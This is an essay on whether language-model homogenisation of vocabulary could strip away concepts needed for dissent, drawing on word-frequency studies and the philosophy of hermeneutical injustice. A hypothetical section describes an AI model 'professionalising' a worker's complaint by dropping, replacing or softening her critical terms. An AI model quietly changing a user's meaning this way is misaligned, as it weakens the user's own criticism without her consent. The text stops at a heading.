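# Could AI-shaped language remove the concepts people need to dissent?

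## What the claim says and what would have to be true

A language model is a computer program that produces text by calculating which words are likely to come next. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chat program that runs on such a model, in late 2022, and people now use language models to draft letters, edit essays, summarise documents and answer questions. Some psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists worry that human language will grow more uniform when so much of it passes through so few systems. A political version of the worry concerns dissent, because people use concepts such as exploitation or conflict of interest to criticise employers, governments and customs. If language models steered a whole society towards other words and ways of seeing things, the criticisms that need those concepts might become difficult to make.

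Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) set out the general worry in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*. They argue that a system which predicts text will favour common phrasings over rare ones, that people who write with it absorb those phrasings, and that the habits then spread through ordinary discourse. They expect this to make wording more uniform and to narrow the range of concepts towards the norms of well-off English speakers in the Global North. The claims about wording and concepts need separate evidence.

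### A weak form and a strong form

The weak form of the claim is that some criticisms become harder to express to others. The critic knows what is wrong but has no terms that a manager or judge would recognise, and so has to explain the idea from scratch each time. The strong form is that some criticisms become hard to think. The person senses that something is wrong but cannot work out what.

A standard example is sexual harassment before anyone had the concept. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* describes women who could not understand their discomfort at certain behaviour at work as harassment, or explain it to others, until consciousness-raising movements gave them the concept. Philosophers call this hermeneutical injustice, the wrong done to people who cannot understand or explain an important experience because their society's shared concepts are deficient.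 The case shows both forms of the claim, but it also limits the strong one. The women who arrived at the concept started without it, so lacking a concept can make a thought slow and difficult to reach without making it impossible.

Definitions in this area sometimes combine the weak and strong forms of the claim. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) quotes a definition of "generative hermeneutical erasure" that covers the "obstruction or eradication" of trusted ways of "articulating and making sense of experiences". Obstructing articulation is the weak form, and eradicating a way of making sense is the strong one. The weak form holds if listeners stop recognising a concept, but showing the strong form requires evidence about the would-be critic's own mind.

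### Word, concept and shared repertoire

A concept is a way of grouping and understanding things, and a word is one label for it. Either can exist without the other. Nearly everyone can recognise and joke about the moment when two people meet in a corridor and both step to the same side, then both step to the other, though English has no settled word for it. Conversely, a borrower may use the words "compound interest" fluently with a bank clerk and still expect the debt to grow by the same amount every year.

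The shared repertoire consists of the concepts that members of a society can expect one another to understand. Philosophers call it the collective hermeneutical resource. Many concepts fall outside it. Sailors, for example, have concepts for rigging that they would need to explain to a passenger before complaining that the rigging was badly set. A concept can therefore drop out of the shared repertoire while many individuals keep it, which would confirm only the weak form of the claim. The strong form does not require adults to forget anything, because a society could also lose a concept if younger people never encountered it.

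### How a model comes to favour some words

Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training they adjust the program's internal numbers until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. The result, a base model, can continue a passage but is an unreliable assistant. Post-training makes it into one. *Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers evaluate base models, lists two usual parts of this stage, instruction tuning and preference tuning. Instruction tuning uses examples of requests with suitable answers. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers, of which a rater has marked one as better, and the developers adjust the model so as to widen the difference

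log p(better answer) − log p(worse answer),

where p is the probability that the model assigns to an answer. Since an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its successive words, a word that turns up slightly more often in the better answers tends to gain, whether or not any rater noticed it. A model's "preference" for a word is this raised probability and implies no taste or intention.

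Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested this explanation on a small version of Llama, Meta's openly available model. They cut 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 in half, had the model complete them before and after post-training, and compared the words it used. "Nuanced" went from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words. They then showed raters pairs of machine-written abstracts of similar length, one with many such words and one with few. Raters chose the version with many 52.4% of the time.

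That preference is slight, and the evidence for it has weaknesses. The researchers excluded nearly half of their participants, mostly for failing attention checks, and the two versions of Llama differ in more than preference tuning. When the rich version contained "nuanced" itself, raters chose it only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward compare this with a dislike of "delve" in an earlier experiment, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), which recruited 201 participants from India. Human ratings probably explain part of a model's vocabulary, but they don't explain all of it.

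Language models can also serve as raters. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, notes that a language model judged half of the preference pairs for OLMo 3, a family of open models whose developers publish a copy after each training stage. He asked one of these models to choose a sauce. The probability of "pesto" was 5% in the base model, 27% after training on example answers and 67% after preference tuning, while "ketchup" fell from 72% to 6%. Brand recommendations also shifted during preference tuning, although the better answer named the brand that the model came to favor in only three of 260,000 preference pairs. Parikh suspects that the judging models are responsible but says he does not know exactly how such leanings arise. This matters for the claim about dissent because a model can acquire a leaning that nobody chose and that hardly any training example contains.

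The resulting gaps between model and human wording can be very large. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, gave an OpenAI model the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences in each language and compared its endings with the journalists' own. In English, "emphasize" occurred in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the journalists'.

Such wording reaches people by three routes. One is conversation, in which somebody asks a question and reads an answer that assumes a particular sense of its terms. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, give the example of a busy employer who asks a model to pick out the most "qualified" applicants and so leaves the meaning of "qualified" to the model.

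Another route is editing, where a model changes a person's own wording before anybody else reads it. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) compared human texts with versions a model had polished and found that the polished versions varied less from one another in linguistic complexity, whether the model was polishing for clarity, fluency or readability.

The remaining route is reading text that other people wrote or revised with a model, which reaches even people who never open a chat program. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) found that, on most measures, the style of Wikipedia articles has recently shifted in the same direction as when models revise them. Sourati and colleagues expect people who only read such text to be susceptible too, because people match one another's tone, but the study they cite for this is from 2014, well before ChatGPT.

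### Six links

For language models to weaken dissent in this way, all of the following would have to hold.

1. Language models favour some words and senses over others. Evidence would be a comparison in which a model and people write in the same context and the model uses some words or senses far more often, and their rivals far less.
2. People take up those words and senses. The best evidence would come from settings where no model can have supplied the wording, such as unscripted speech.
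3. Alternatives become rarer. A researcher would have to find, across many speakers or writers, a fall in the words and senses that compete with the model-favoured ones, beyond any decline already under way.
4. The concepts that those alternatives carried become less available. Evidence would be that people with heavy exposure to model-written text find it harder to recognise, apply or explain a given concept, even in their own words.
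5. Criticism that depends on those concepts weakens. This would show as complaints of a particular kind growing rarer, or meeting more incomprehension, while the wrong they concern continues.
6. Nobody repairs the loss. Evidence would be a concept that stays out of use for many years although people need it and are free to revive it or coin a new one.

The claim needs every link to hold, so good evidence for one link can't replace evidence for another. If each of the six links has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do, the whole chain has about a 26% chance. The weak and strong forms of the claim differ at the fourth link, where "less available" can mean either that listeners no longer understand the concept or that the critic no longer thinks of it. Without the sixth link, there could still be harm, but it would be temporary.

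Much criticism relies on very common concepts, such as unfairness, cruelty and lying, which no plausible change of vocabulary would remove, so the fifth link can't be taken for granted. The claim is most credible for criticisms that depend on a specialised concept with no short paraphrase.

### From uptake to narrowing, and from narrowing to loss

Uptake means that people use a model-favoured word or sense themselves, without the model's help. Narrowing is a fall in the variety of words, senses or concepts in use across a population. Uptake can happen without narrowing, since a speaker who starts using "underscore" need not stop using "stress" or "show". *Exploring the Structure of AI-Induced Language Change in Scientific English* (2025) found that when "crucial" rose sharply in the abstracts of biomedical papers, five of its synonyms rose too, though less sharply. *Model Misalignment and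 Language Change* (2025) found that some ordinary synonyms of model-favoured words did become slightly less common in unscripted speech, with "explore" falling from 69 to 67 uses per million words and "understand" from 588 to 574.

The largest test so far points the same way. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, examined 2.5 million scientific papers from 2015 to 2025. Of 14,484 dictionary words, 796 surged after 2022 and 199 declined, among them "good" and "happen". But the trend in word variety within papers, measured as the share of distinct words in successive stretches of 50, did not change significantly in 2022 in any of the five disciplines. Word counts from published papers also cannot show, on their own, whether an author adopted a word or a model inserted it. Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich (2025), in *Testing English News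 Articles for Lexical Homogenization*, likewise found that language models had influenced English news but measured no homogenisation, and proposed that later studies try different measures.

Vocabulary can grow within each document while shrinking across all of them. Suppose that a hundred writers each use 100 unusual words that no one else uses, and then all switch to the same 110. Each document now has a richer vocabulary, but the number of unusual words in use across the group has fallen from 10,000 to 110. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) reports that an abstract from 2026 contains about a tenth more distinct words than one of the same length from 2022. We can't tell from this figure whether Korean abstracts as a whole have become less varied. Bekkerman and colleagues did compare papers with one another, and found that physics and mathematics stayed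 as varied as before, while computer science had been converging since well before 2022. An apparent drop in variety in the health and life sciences came largely from standard passages on licensing and authors' roles.

Models may also multiply ways of writing. In *Language models and language change*, Trott contrasts the homogenisation hypothesis with a "nova" hypothesis, in which each user or model develops a micro-language, and suggests asking whether most people use the same model. That may matter less than it seems, because different models can give similar answers. When Parikh put his brand questions to 102 models, the most popular recommendation in a category made up 60 to 69% of the answers, depending on the wording. But those questions were short and had no personal context, so real conversations may vary more.

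Vocabulary can narrow without anyone losing a concept. For several decades of the twentieth century, the most common name for an X-ray picture was "Roentgenogram". *Statistical Laws Governing Fluctuations in Word Use* (2011) traces how "X-ray" replaced that word, but doctors kept using the same kind of picture.

Concepts can also become fewer or narrower while vocabulary stays varied. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, had versions of OLMo 3 answer each prompt sixteen times. The average distance in meaning between answers, on a scale where 0 means no difference, fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 or 0.11 after post-training, depending on the version, but the variety of wording held steady or rose. These are a model's answers, and people's language might not change in the same way. Still, a count of distinct words would have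 missed the change. It would also miss what Gur-Arieh and colleagues call ambiguity collapse, in which a model settles on one meaning for a term that legitimately has several. For example, employers may write "qualified" as often as before but use it in a narrower sense.

Overall word variety can rise even as one kind of word becomes less common. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found that word variety in the abstracts of engineering articles was 4.3% higher than earlier trends predicted, while the qualifying words scientists use to signal uncertainty were 13.0% less common than predicted. A test of the claim about dissent would have to track particular concepts used in criticism in the same way, including when they are paraphrased.

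Permanence is the hardest part of the claim to establish. *Is language evolution grinding to a halt?* (2015) estimated the rate at which words in English fiction died in the late 1800s. The estimate is about 10% using records up to 1900, but less than 0.001% using records up to 2000, because words that looked dead came back. Researchers have only about four years of data since ChatGPT appeared, and "delve", the best-known word that models use unusually often, had already fallen sharply in scientific papers by 2025. Restoring a lost concept also takes more than coining a word. *Surfacing and Applying Meaning* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people in Taiwan, distinguishes forming interpretive resources, which communities do by sharing experiences, from accessing them and from applying them. A group can form a concept without changing the shared repertoire if outsiders never encounter that concept.

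## Philosophical accounts of missing and crowded-out concepts

Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) gives the best-known account of how a missing concept can wrong somebody. Fricker first defined hermeneutical injustice as having "some significant area of one's social experience obscured from collective understanding" because of hermeneutical marginalisation. *Transparency Politics and Its Limits* (Clanchy 2023) uses a later definition that Fricker wrote with Katharine Jenkins. Under that definition, a person suffers the injustice when she tries and fails to make a significant social experience intelligible, to herself or to others, and marginalisation is a significant cause of the failure.

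A group is hermeneutically marginalised when it is excluded from making and spreading concepts, or limited to minor roles in that work. Fricker mentions journalism, politics, academia and law as places where this work happens. Her definition of hermeneutical injustice requires a history of such unfair treatment as well as a failure of understanding, and much of the later dispute is about cases that have only one of the two.

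### What happened to Carmita Wood

Fricker's main example is Carmita Wood, who began working in a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell University in 1966. Five years later she became the first woman to be an administrative assistant there. The promotion brought her into regular contact with a distinguished professor. According to Clanchy, who draws on two published histories, the professor would brush against her breasts while reaching for papers, or stand where she could see him and move his hand suggestively in his pocket. By 1974 the stress had given Wood chronic pain in her arm that several doctors could not relieve. She applied for a transfer to another department, did not get it, and quit.

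Wood had two children to feed, so she applied to the New York Department of Labor for unemployment benefits. An official asked why she had left her job. According to Susan Brownmiller's memoir *In Our Time*, Wood was "at a loss to describe the hateful episodes" and said only that her reasons were personal. The department turned her down, and she appealed.

In 1975, after losing her appeal or while it was still pending (accounts differ), Wood went to Lin Farley, a former colleague who belonged to a feminist consciousness-raising group, where women compared experiences that each had taken for a private trouble. Every woman in the group had experienced something like what Wood described. They decided to hold a speak-out, a public meeting at which women would describe such treatment, and needed a name for the treatment to use in the advertisements. One of them recalled that when someone proposed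 "sexual harassment", the group instantly agreed that the term described what had happened to them.

Fricker explains the earlier lack of the concept in three steps. First, women had little part in the professions that make and spread concepts. Second, people try hardest to understand what it benefits them to understand. Third, the men who dominated those professions had nothing to gain from seeing such behaviour as a serious wrong. Clanchy (2023), in *Whose Hermeneutical Marginalization?*, notes that people can be mistaken about what benefits them, and amends the second step to say that they try hardest to understand what they *think* it benefits them to understand.

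Clanchy explains how the concept of sexual harassment could have helped Wood at the benefits office with an idea from the philosopher Rachel Fraser, who judges how well a concept fits a purpose by the conclusions that listeners readily draw from it. The official was unlikely to conclude from "the professor made me feel uncomfortable" that Wood had suffered a serious wrong and deserved benefits, but he might well have concluded this from "the professor sexually harassed me". This works only where listeners already accept the step from the phrase to the conclusion, so Wood needed the concept to be in the shared repertoire. Coining the phrase herself on her way to the interview would not have helped the official understand.

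### Concepts outside the shared repertoire

José Medina, Rebecca Mason and Kristie Dotson each objected that Fricker leaves out marginalised groups who already have the concepts they need. Goetze's *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice* (2018) calls the making of such concepts hermeneutical dissent. One example is Tyler Ford, an activist who is agender (without a gender). Other people in LGBTQ+ communities may understand Ford well, while strangers keep trying to work out whether Ford is a man or a woman.

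The disagreement is about what "collective" means. Suppose that each group in a society has its own set of concepts. Medina took Fricker's collective resource to be all of these sets combined. A concept is missing from the combined set only if every group lacks it, so Ford would suffer no hermeneutical injustice. Mason and Dotson took Fricker to recognise a single set that everyone depends on, which would make hermeneutical dissent impossible. Fricker replied in 2016 that she had meant the overlap between the sets, which contains only meanings that "just about anyone" can use and expect just about anyone else to understand. A concept is missing from the overlap if even one group lacks it, so Ford can have the concept and still face a gap in the collective resource.

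If the definition is taken literally, the overlap would be very small, because any concept that one group lacked would fall outside it. The phrase "just about anyone" loosens the definition but doesn't specify how many people must lack a concept, or how powerful they must be, before there is a gap. One official's understanding can matter more to a woman claiming unemployment benefits than the understanding of a million other people.

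Goetze also finds that Fricker wavers between two accounts of the harm. Sometimes she describes it as cognitive, meaning that the person cannot make sense of her own experience, and sometimes as communicative, meaning that the person understands it but can't get others to. Goetze treats these as two forms of one harm, in which an important experience is unintelligible at some crucial moment. The weak form of the claim about dissent predicts something close to the communicative harm, and the strong form predicts something close to the cognitive harm.

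The harm a person suffers depends on who has the concept. Goetze uses this to distinguish six kinds of hermeneutical injustice, all of which involve a concept missing from the shared repertoire.

| Species | Does the person have the concept? | Does her own group? | Does another group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effacement | No | No | No |
| Isolation | Yes | No | No |
| Separation | No | No | Yes |
| Ghettoization | Yes | Yes | No |
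| Exportation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Obstruction | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In effacement, nobody has the concept, and the people who need it have had no chance to meet and develop one. Goetze classifies Wood's situation before the group met as effacement.

In isolation, one person understands something that nobody around her does. Goetze doubts that anyone could reach this state by inventing a concept alone. This doubt draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that a person with a purely private term cannot check that she is using it consistently. But somebody could be left alone with a concept that others once shared. Goetze imagines the last survivor of an indigenous culture, whose neighbours cannot understand what hunting means to him. With nobody to reinforce his understanding, he may gradually lose it. This possibility matters for the claim about dissent because it would turn a weak loss, in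 which others stop understanding a concept, into a strong one, in which the person who kept it also becomes unsure of it.

Separation occurs when someone lacks a concept that strangers could give her. Wendy Sanford, an upper-class Republican, became depressed after the birth of her son, and she and her husband blamed her for it. A friend persuaded her to attend a feminist seminar. There she learned about postpartum depression from people she would not normally have met, and realised that she was not at fault.

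In ghettoization, a whole group shares a concept that outsiders lack. Black migrants from the Commonwealth came to Britain after the Second World War as citizens and saw their struggle as one for citizens' rights. Many white Britons saw only a question of whether to accept newcomers. The migrants could easily explain their position to one another, but not to the people whose cooperation they needed.

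Exportation happens when someone learns a concept from another group but cannot pass it on to her own group. Goetze imagines Sanford going home and telling her husband that her depression has physical and social causes, and him replying that feminists have been putting ideas in her head.

Obstruction comes last in Sanford's imagined story. By then she, her new feminist friends and much of the public have the concept, but some people still lack it or actively resist it, and it remains outside the shared repertoire.

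In four of Goetze's six species, the person understands her own situation. Only effacement and separation involve the cognitive harm, and separation can end quickly if she meets people who have the concept she lacks. The scheme simplifies by assuming that if a group has a concept, all its members do. It also classifies cases without counting them, so it doesn't show which species are common. It does show that a concept can be missing from the shared repertoire while many people still think with it.

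### Whether anybody lacked the concept

In *White Feminist Gaslighting*, Berenstain denies that the understanding of sexual harassment began at Cornell. Black women had been describing and resisting it for generations, first under slavery and then as servants in white households. Mabel Lincoln, a former domestic worker, told the anthropologist John Gwaltney that a working woman would be "called out of your name and asked out of your clothes". She said most people will take whatever they think they can get, however wrong it is to ask. Nancy White, who had worked for more than sixty-four years, told Gwaltney that white men knew their behaviour was wrong and relied on nobody being able to stop them. She said white women saw it and kept quiet because they depended on those men.

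Neither woman used the phrase "sexual harassment" in these passages. But they grouped separate incidents as one kind of thing and explained it by power and impunity, which is much of what the later concept is used for. Their concept was arguably narrower, tied to white employers and Black servants. Even so, Goetze's claim that no community had tools that fully captured the experience depends heavily on the word "fully". If Wood did lack the concept, her case looks more like separation than effacement.

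Berenstain adds that Fricker could have known this. Brownmiller's memoir discusses the prominence of Black women in early harassment lawsuits in the chapter from which Fricker took Wood's story, between two passages that Fricker quotes. Berenstain concludes that the omission was wilful. The passage's position is good evidence that Fricker saw it, but doesn't show why she left it out. The criticism does not depend on her reasons. Berenstain defines structural gaslighting as obscuring the links between oppression and the harm it produces, whether or not anyone intends to. The criticism also does not depend on Wood's race. Clanchy describes her as Black, while Berenstain mentions a 1940 census entry, under Wood's maiden name, that lists her as white.

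The charge also applies to Fricker's theory. Berenstain points out that Hortense Spillers had written in 1984 of a "lexical gap" where knowledge of Black women's sexuality should be. Clanchy likewise cites Betty Friedan, who in 1963 called the dissatisfaction of American housewives "the problem that has no name."

### What Wood did without the word

Wood objected to her treatment before there was a word for it in 1975, so dissent did not depend on having the word. While she still worked at Cornell, she complained about the professor to a superior and got nowhere. She then tried to transfer, quit, claimed benefits, appealed when the department refused them, and took her story to a feminist group. At a hearing she used ordinary words, calling the professor a "dirty old man" and saying that he treated women as "second-class citizens and inferior beings". The hearing may have taken place after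 she met Farley's group, so the earlier complaint is better evidence of what she understood on her own.

Fricker's contrary claim, that Wood could not make sense of the experience even to herself, has little support. Berenstain objects that it relies on Brownmiller's impressions of Wood's state of mind, not on anything Wood said. Several philosophers find it hard to reconcile with Wood's decision to seek help from a feminist group, so Clanchy discusses only the conversation at the benefits office. Even that conversation has more than one explanation. None of the reasons listed on the claim form matched hers, and she may have known exactly what had happened but not wanted to describe it to a stranger.

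So the inference from "no word" to "no dissent" fails in the case philosophers most often use to illustrate the danger. Goetze likewise notes that a "barely intelligible" experience cannot be wholly beyond thought, since groups do work out new concepts. But we know about Wood because she kept objecting until she found others. Women who felt the same discomfort, blamed themselves and said nothing left no record, and their silence is what we would expect if the strong form were true. Wood's case shows that people can dissent without a word for what they object to, but not how often they do.

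The group recognised a common pattern while Wood was telling her story, before they had a name for it. They looked for a phrase because they had a meeting to advertise. The phrase let them reach strangers, who could read it on a poster and realise that it described something in their own lives without first hearing Wood's story.

A legal remedy also depended on connecting harassment to discrimination, a concept the law already had. Courts had treated such behaviour as a private matter outside employment discrimination law. In 1976 Diane Williams won a case against an employer that had dismissed her after she refused her supervisor's advances, the first case to establish sexual harassment as a violation of civil rights at work. Ten years later, in Mechelle Vinson's case, the Supreme Court held that a company can be responsible for a supervisor's harassment even if it did not know of it. Both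 women were Black, as Berenstain stresses. Pamela Price, who sued Yale University after a professor retaliated against her for refusing him, also connected harassment to discrimination when she described her experience as "racist sexual discrimination".

How much harm a missing concept does also depends on institutional rules. Clanchy points out that Wood needed the official to understand her only because New York paid benefits to people with an approved reason for quitting. With a generous basic income paid to everybody, she could have quit without explaining why. She would still have lacked the concept, and with it a way to hold the professor to account.

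### Concepts that everyone has and nobody applies

Philosophers disagree about what counts as a gap. Clanchy notes that Arianna Falbo takes Fricker's "gap" to mean that a concept is absent. Falbo argues that, on this reading, hermeneutical injustice can also occur without a gap, because a distorting concept can crowd out a more accurate one that everybody already has.

Falbo's main case is that of Brock Turner, a Stanford student and swimmer convicted of sexually assaulting Chanel Miller while she was unconscious. Miller knew what had happened to her, and nobody lacked the concept of a rapist. But Turner's father wrote to the judge about his son's swimming and schoolwork, and a childhood friend wrote that Turner was no monster and that rape on campus is not always committed by rapists. The judge sentenced him to six months in jail, and he served three. Falbo argues that people saw Turner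 as a golden boy, the gifted and popular young man who can do no wrong, and pictured rapists as strangers or monsters. Because they already saw him as a golden boy, the concept of a rapist seemed not to fit him.

Falbo distinguishes having a concept from applying it. A person can know what a fruit is and still fail to count an avocado as one, because she associates fruit with sweetness. Similarly, people who have a better concept may apply a distorting one instead, either because they favor it when they consider both or because it comes to mind so early that they never consider the better one. Falbo calls this injustice positive because it comes from the presence of a bad concept, and calls the kind Wood suffered negative because it comes from the absence of a good one.

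There are simpler explanations of the Turner case. His father and his friend had obvious reasons to excuse him. Those who doubted Miller may just have committed what Fricker calls testimonial injustice, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as giving someone too little credibility because of prejudice. Falbo's explanation gains some support from a second case, in which a judge declined to have a sixteen-year-old tried as an adult for rape, citing his good family, his college prospects and his rank in the Boy Scouts. Two cases can illustrate the mechanism, but they are too few to show how common it is.

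Clanchy would count many such cases as gaps, because Clanchy's broader reading includes any case where the available concepts fit badly. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it has practical consequences. Someone has to create a missing concept, whereas a new word may not help when a concept is crowded out, because people already have a word for it. As with "qualified" in ambiguity collapse, counting words would not detect crowding out, because people could still say "rapist" as often as before. Both problems can also occur together, as when Sanford had no concept of postpartum depression and had the idea of a personal failing in its place.

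According to a related argument, a society can have too many concepts. Some American colleges use the term "nonconsensual sex" for sex with someone who is unconscious or only partly conscious, which lets them treat it as a breach of the honour code instead of a felony. People still have the concept of rape, but they now apply it to fewer cases. The other example is "reverse racism". The objection is that if racism is a system that disadvantages people of colour, anyone who believes in reverse racism misunderstands racism. This example is weaker because it depends on that definition. Someone who defines racism as hostility towards people because of their race will say that anybody can suffer it, and the dispute is then about which definition is better.

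On this view, excess concepts tend to appear after a marginalised group has won acceptance for its own concept, as a way to weaken it. If so, the number of concepts in use can grow while the one a critic needs applies to fewer and fewer cases.

### Injustice or misfortune

People can stop using a concept without anyone's ill will, simply because a more common one comes more easily. If this leaves someone unable to explain a wrong, Fricker would call it an injustice or only bad luck depending on whether the person is marginalised. She regards a person whose medical condition is poorly understood as unlucky, not wronged. Berenstain, following Shelley Tremain, replies that this kind of ignorance is itself a product of how society treats disabled people, and that calling it bad luck hides the cause.

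Fricker tests her view on Joe, a journalist in Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*. Jed Parry, who wants to convert Joe to Christianity, follows him and telephones him at all hours. Joe tells the police that Parry is harassing him. The officer asks whether Parry has harmed him, threatened him or his property, or tried to blackmail him. When Joe says no, the officer tells him that the country has religious freedom, and Parry later tries to kill Joe.

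Fricker counts this as an injustice, so she must say that Joe is marginalised in this one small matter. Clanchy finds that implausible, since Joe is white, educated and straight, and works in a profession that spreads concepts. Clanchy instead drops the requirement that the victim belong to the marginalised group. Most victims of stalking are women, but mainly men shaped the concept, as crime reporters, horror film-makers and legislators. California passed the first American law against stalking in 1990, after a fan murdered an actress. An officer who had learned about stalking from such sources would be unlikely to think of a male journalist with a religious admirer. If so, women's marginalisation produced the gap that incidentally harmed Joe.

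Clanchy's second example does not depend on guessing what a fictional policeman would have thought. In it, a boss harasses a man, Smith, in the early 1970s exactly as the professor harassed Wood. Smith quits, cannot explain why, and gets no benefits. It would be odd to say that Wood suffered an injustice and Smith did not. Clanchy still requires that the gap result from *some* group's marginalisation. Otherwise, Joe's failure to make himself understood would be harmful but not unjust.

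By this standard, a purely statistical loss is a misfortune, but few losses would be purely statistical. A tendency to replace rare expressions with common ones can operate without prejudice, but the rarity of a group's concepts in print depends partly on who was able to publish. If newspapers and universities excluded a group for generations, its concepts are scarce for that reason, and losing them because they are scarce is a result of marginalisation. Bell-ringers' terms, by contrast, are rare because there are few bell-ringers, so their loss would not result from marginalisation. Many real cases would involve both kinds of rarity. Fricker's later definition requires only that marginalisation be a "significant causal factor", which sets no clear threshold.

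According to the argument about excess concepts, injustice can also arise through hermeneutical domination, in which one group has too much influence over which concepts everyone uses. This could be unfair even if nobody had excluded anyone, and it would cover the influence of a few companies whose products set the wording for millions of people. It also matters whether anyone could have acted. If an institution knows that its forms or software are driving out a concept people need and does nothing, it can't attribute the result to bad luck.

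The answer affects who owes a remedy to whom, but not whether a criticism has become harder to voice. The claim about dissent can therefore be true even if nobody is at fault for the loss.

### Four positions of a dissenter

A person who wants to object to something may be in one of four positions. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would happen if somebody said the missing word.

1. **No concept.** The dissenter would not understand the word at first, but once someone explained it she would recognise her own experience, as Sanford did at the seminar. She needs contact with people who have the concept or, if nobody has it, with others in her situation.
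2. **A concept that others do not understand.** She would understand the word and her listeners would not. Ford is in this position with strangers. She has to teach before she can complain, and the listeners who matter most may refuse to learn.
3. **A concept overridden by another.** Everyone would understand the word, and the listeners would deny that it applied. Miller was in this position with Turner's defenders. Further explanation of the concept would not help her, because the obstacle is a rival description of the case.
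4. **A concept known but rarely used.** Everyone would understand the word and agree that it applied, but nobody had thought of it. A worker whose employer keeps back her overtime pay might say that it isn't fair, and accept "wage theft" at once when a colleague suggests it.

The fourth position is the mildest, since a reminder is enough to end it. A mere preference for common words would produce this position before the others, because it makes a concept less likely to come up without making anybody forget it. The fourth position could turn into the second if people who had never met the concept replaced those who knew it, and into the first if the remaining users stopped understanding it, like Goetze's last survivor. Both changes would take far longer than a shift in word frequency, and either would stop if people kept teaching the concept to newcomers.

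## Philosophical accounts of how language models could remove concepts

Several philosophers and computer scientists have proposed ways language models could put dissenters in one of these four positions. They mostly write about whole cultures and institutions, but the steps are easier to follow in a single letter.

### A complaint about tracking

Suppose Dana, a warehouse worker, drafts this complaint to her manager: "You gave us wrist scanners to find parcels, and now you use them to time our toilet breaks. That is function creep. It is also surveillance, and it violates our privacy. You are punishing people for having bodies." Function creep means using a technology for purposes beyond the one people originally accepted. If Dana asks an AI assistant to make the complaint more professional, the assistant could alter her criticism in four ways.

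The assistant could leave out the sentence about function creep. Dana would still have the concept. If her manager has it too, he would accept it as soon as somebody mentioned it, so the omission puts her in the fourth position, where people know a concept but rarely use it. If he has never come across the concept, Dana was already in the second position before she opened the assistant, and with the sentence gone she loses a chance to teach him.

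In the third position, one concept overrides another. For example, the assistant could also replace "surveillance" with "performance monitoring", a phrase familiar from company policies. The manager knows what surveillance is, but the new wording makes it easier for him to see the scanners as ordinary management. If Dana later says "surveillance", he may deny that the word applies.

A contested word can stay in the letter and still lose the sense Dana intended. Dana uses "privacy" to mean not being watched. If the assistant adds a request to store the scanner data securely, the manager can truthfully answer that the company encrypts the data, and consider the matter closed. Dana is again in the third position, but she may find it harder to see why, because both concepts are called "privacy".

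The assistant could instead turn her last sentence into "Some colleagues would welcome clarity about how the company records breaks." This kind of softening produces none of the four positions. Dana and her manager both still have the concept of punishment, and no rival has displaced it. But the letter no longer contains an accusation, so criticism can weaken without anyone losing a concept.

None of these edits puts Dana in the first position, where the dissenter lacks the concept, because she wrote the words herself and can put them back. A new colleague who has never heard of function creep and asks the assistant to write the whole letter is worse off, because if the letter omits the concept, she will still lack it.

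### From common wording to common thoughts

Sourati and colleagues argue that models favour common phrasings and that their users absorb them. If they are right, we would expect omission and replacement. Developers then train new models partly on text from older ones, which narrows the training text again. What people see and hear also affects which memories and ideas come to mind. People in different places used to get different cues from their surroundings, but a few widely used models now give similar cues to millions of people, so their ideas should converge too.

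A model that predicts accurately can still use uncommon phrasings about as often as people do. Suppose one in ten complaints like Dana's mentions function creep. An accurate model gives the term a probability of about 10%, and if the program picks words at random according to their probabilities, about a tenth of its letters will include the term. The term disappears only if the program always picks the likeliest wording, or if post-training has made that wording even more likely. Karouzos and colleagues' finding that a model's answers grew closer in meaning after post-training suggests that post-training is responsible. Sourati and colleagues also mention post-training but treat prediction as the main driver. The difference matters in practice because developers can change how they post-train a language model but can't stop it from relying on prediction.

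The step from changes in expression to changes in thought matters most for dissent and has the least direct support. Sourati and colleagues base it on short writing experiments and on research into how cues and groups influence people's ideas, much of which predates ChatGPT. They acknowledge that the field lacks studies that follow users over time and test whether any change in their reasoning is reversible. Even if changes in expression do change thought, the result would at first be only what the fourth position describes.

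Users can ask for alternatives, but this may not give them a full range of views. Dana could request five versions, or one that a union organiser might write. Sourati and colleagues say that when researchers ask a model for the views of a particular group, it often returns something close to the group's average opinion, and sometimes an outsider's stereotype. They add that people tend to pick from a model's suggestions as long as one is good enough, instead of writing their own instructions. Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, argues that a user has to know something about other views before she can press a model for them.

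Dana's new colleague can't ask about function creep by name, but she could describe the scanners and ask a model whether there is a word for what bothers her. To do that, she only needs to sense that something is wrong. In *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024) propose using models in roughly this way. A chat program could suggest other interpretations of an experience, find comparable stories from history or, with consent, pass on what other users have been through. It might do for an isolated person what the feminist seminar did for Wendy Sanford, though Kay and colleagues do not think it could replace meeting and organising with other people.

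### Concepts missing from the default answer

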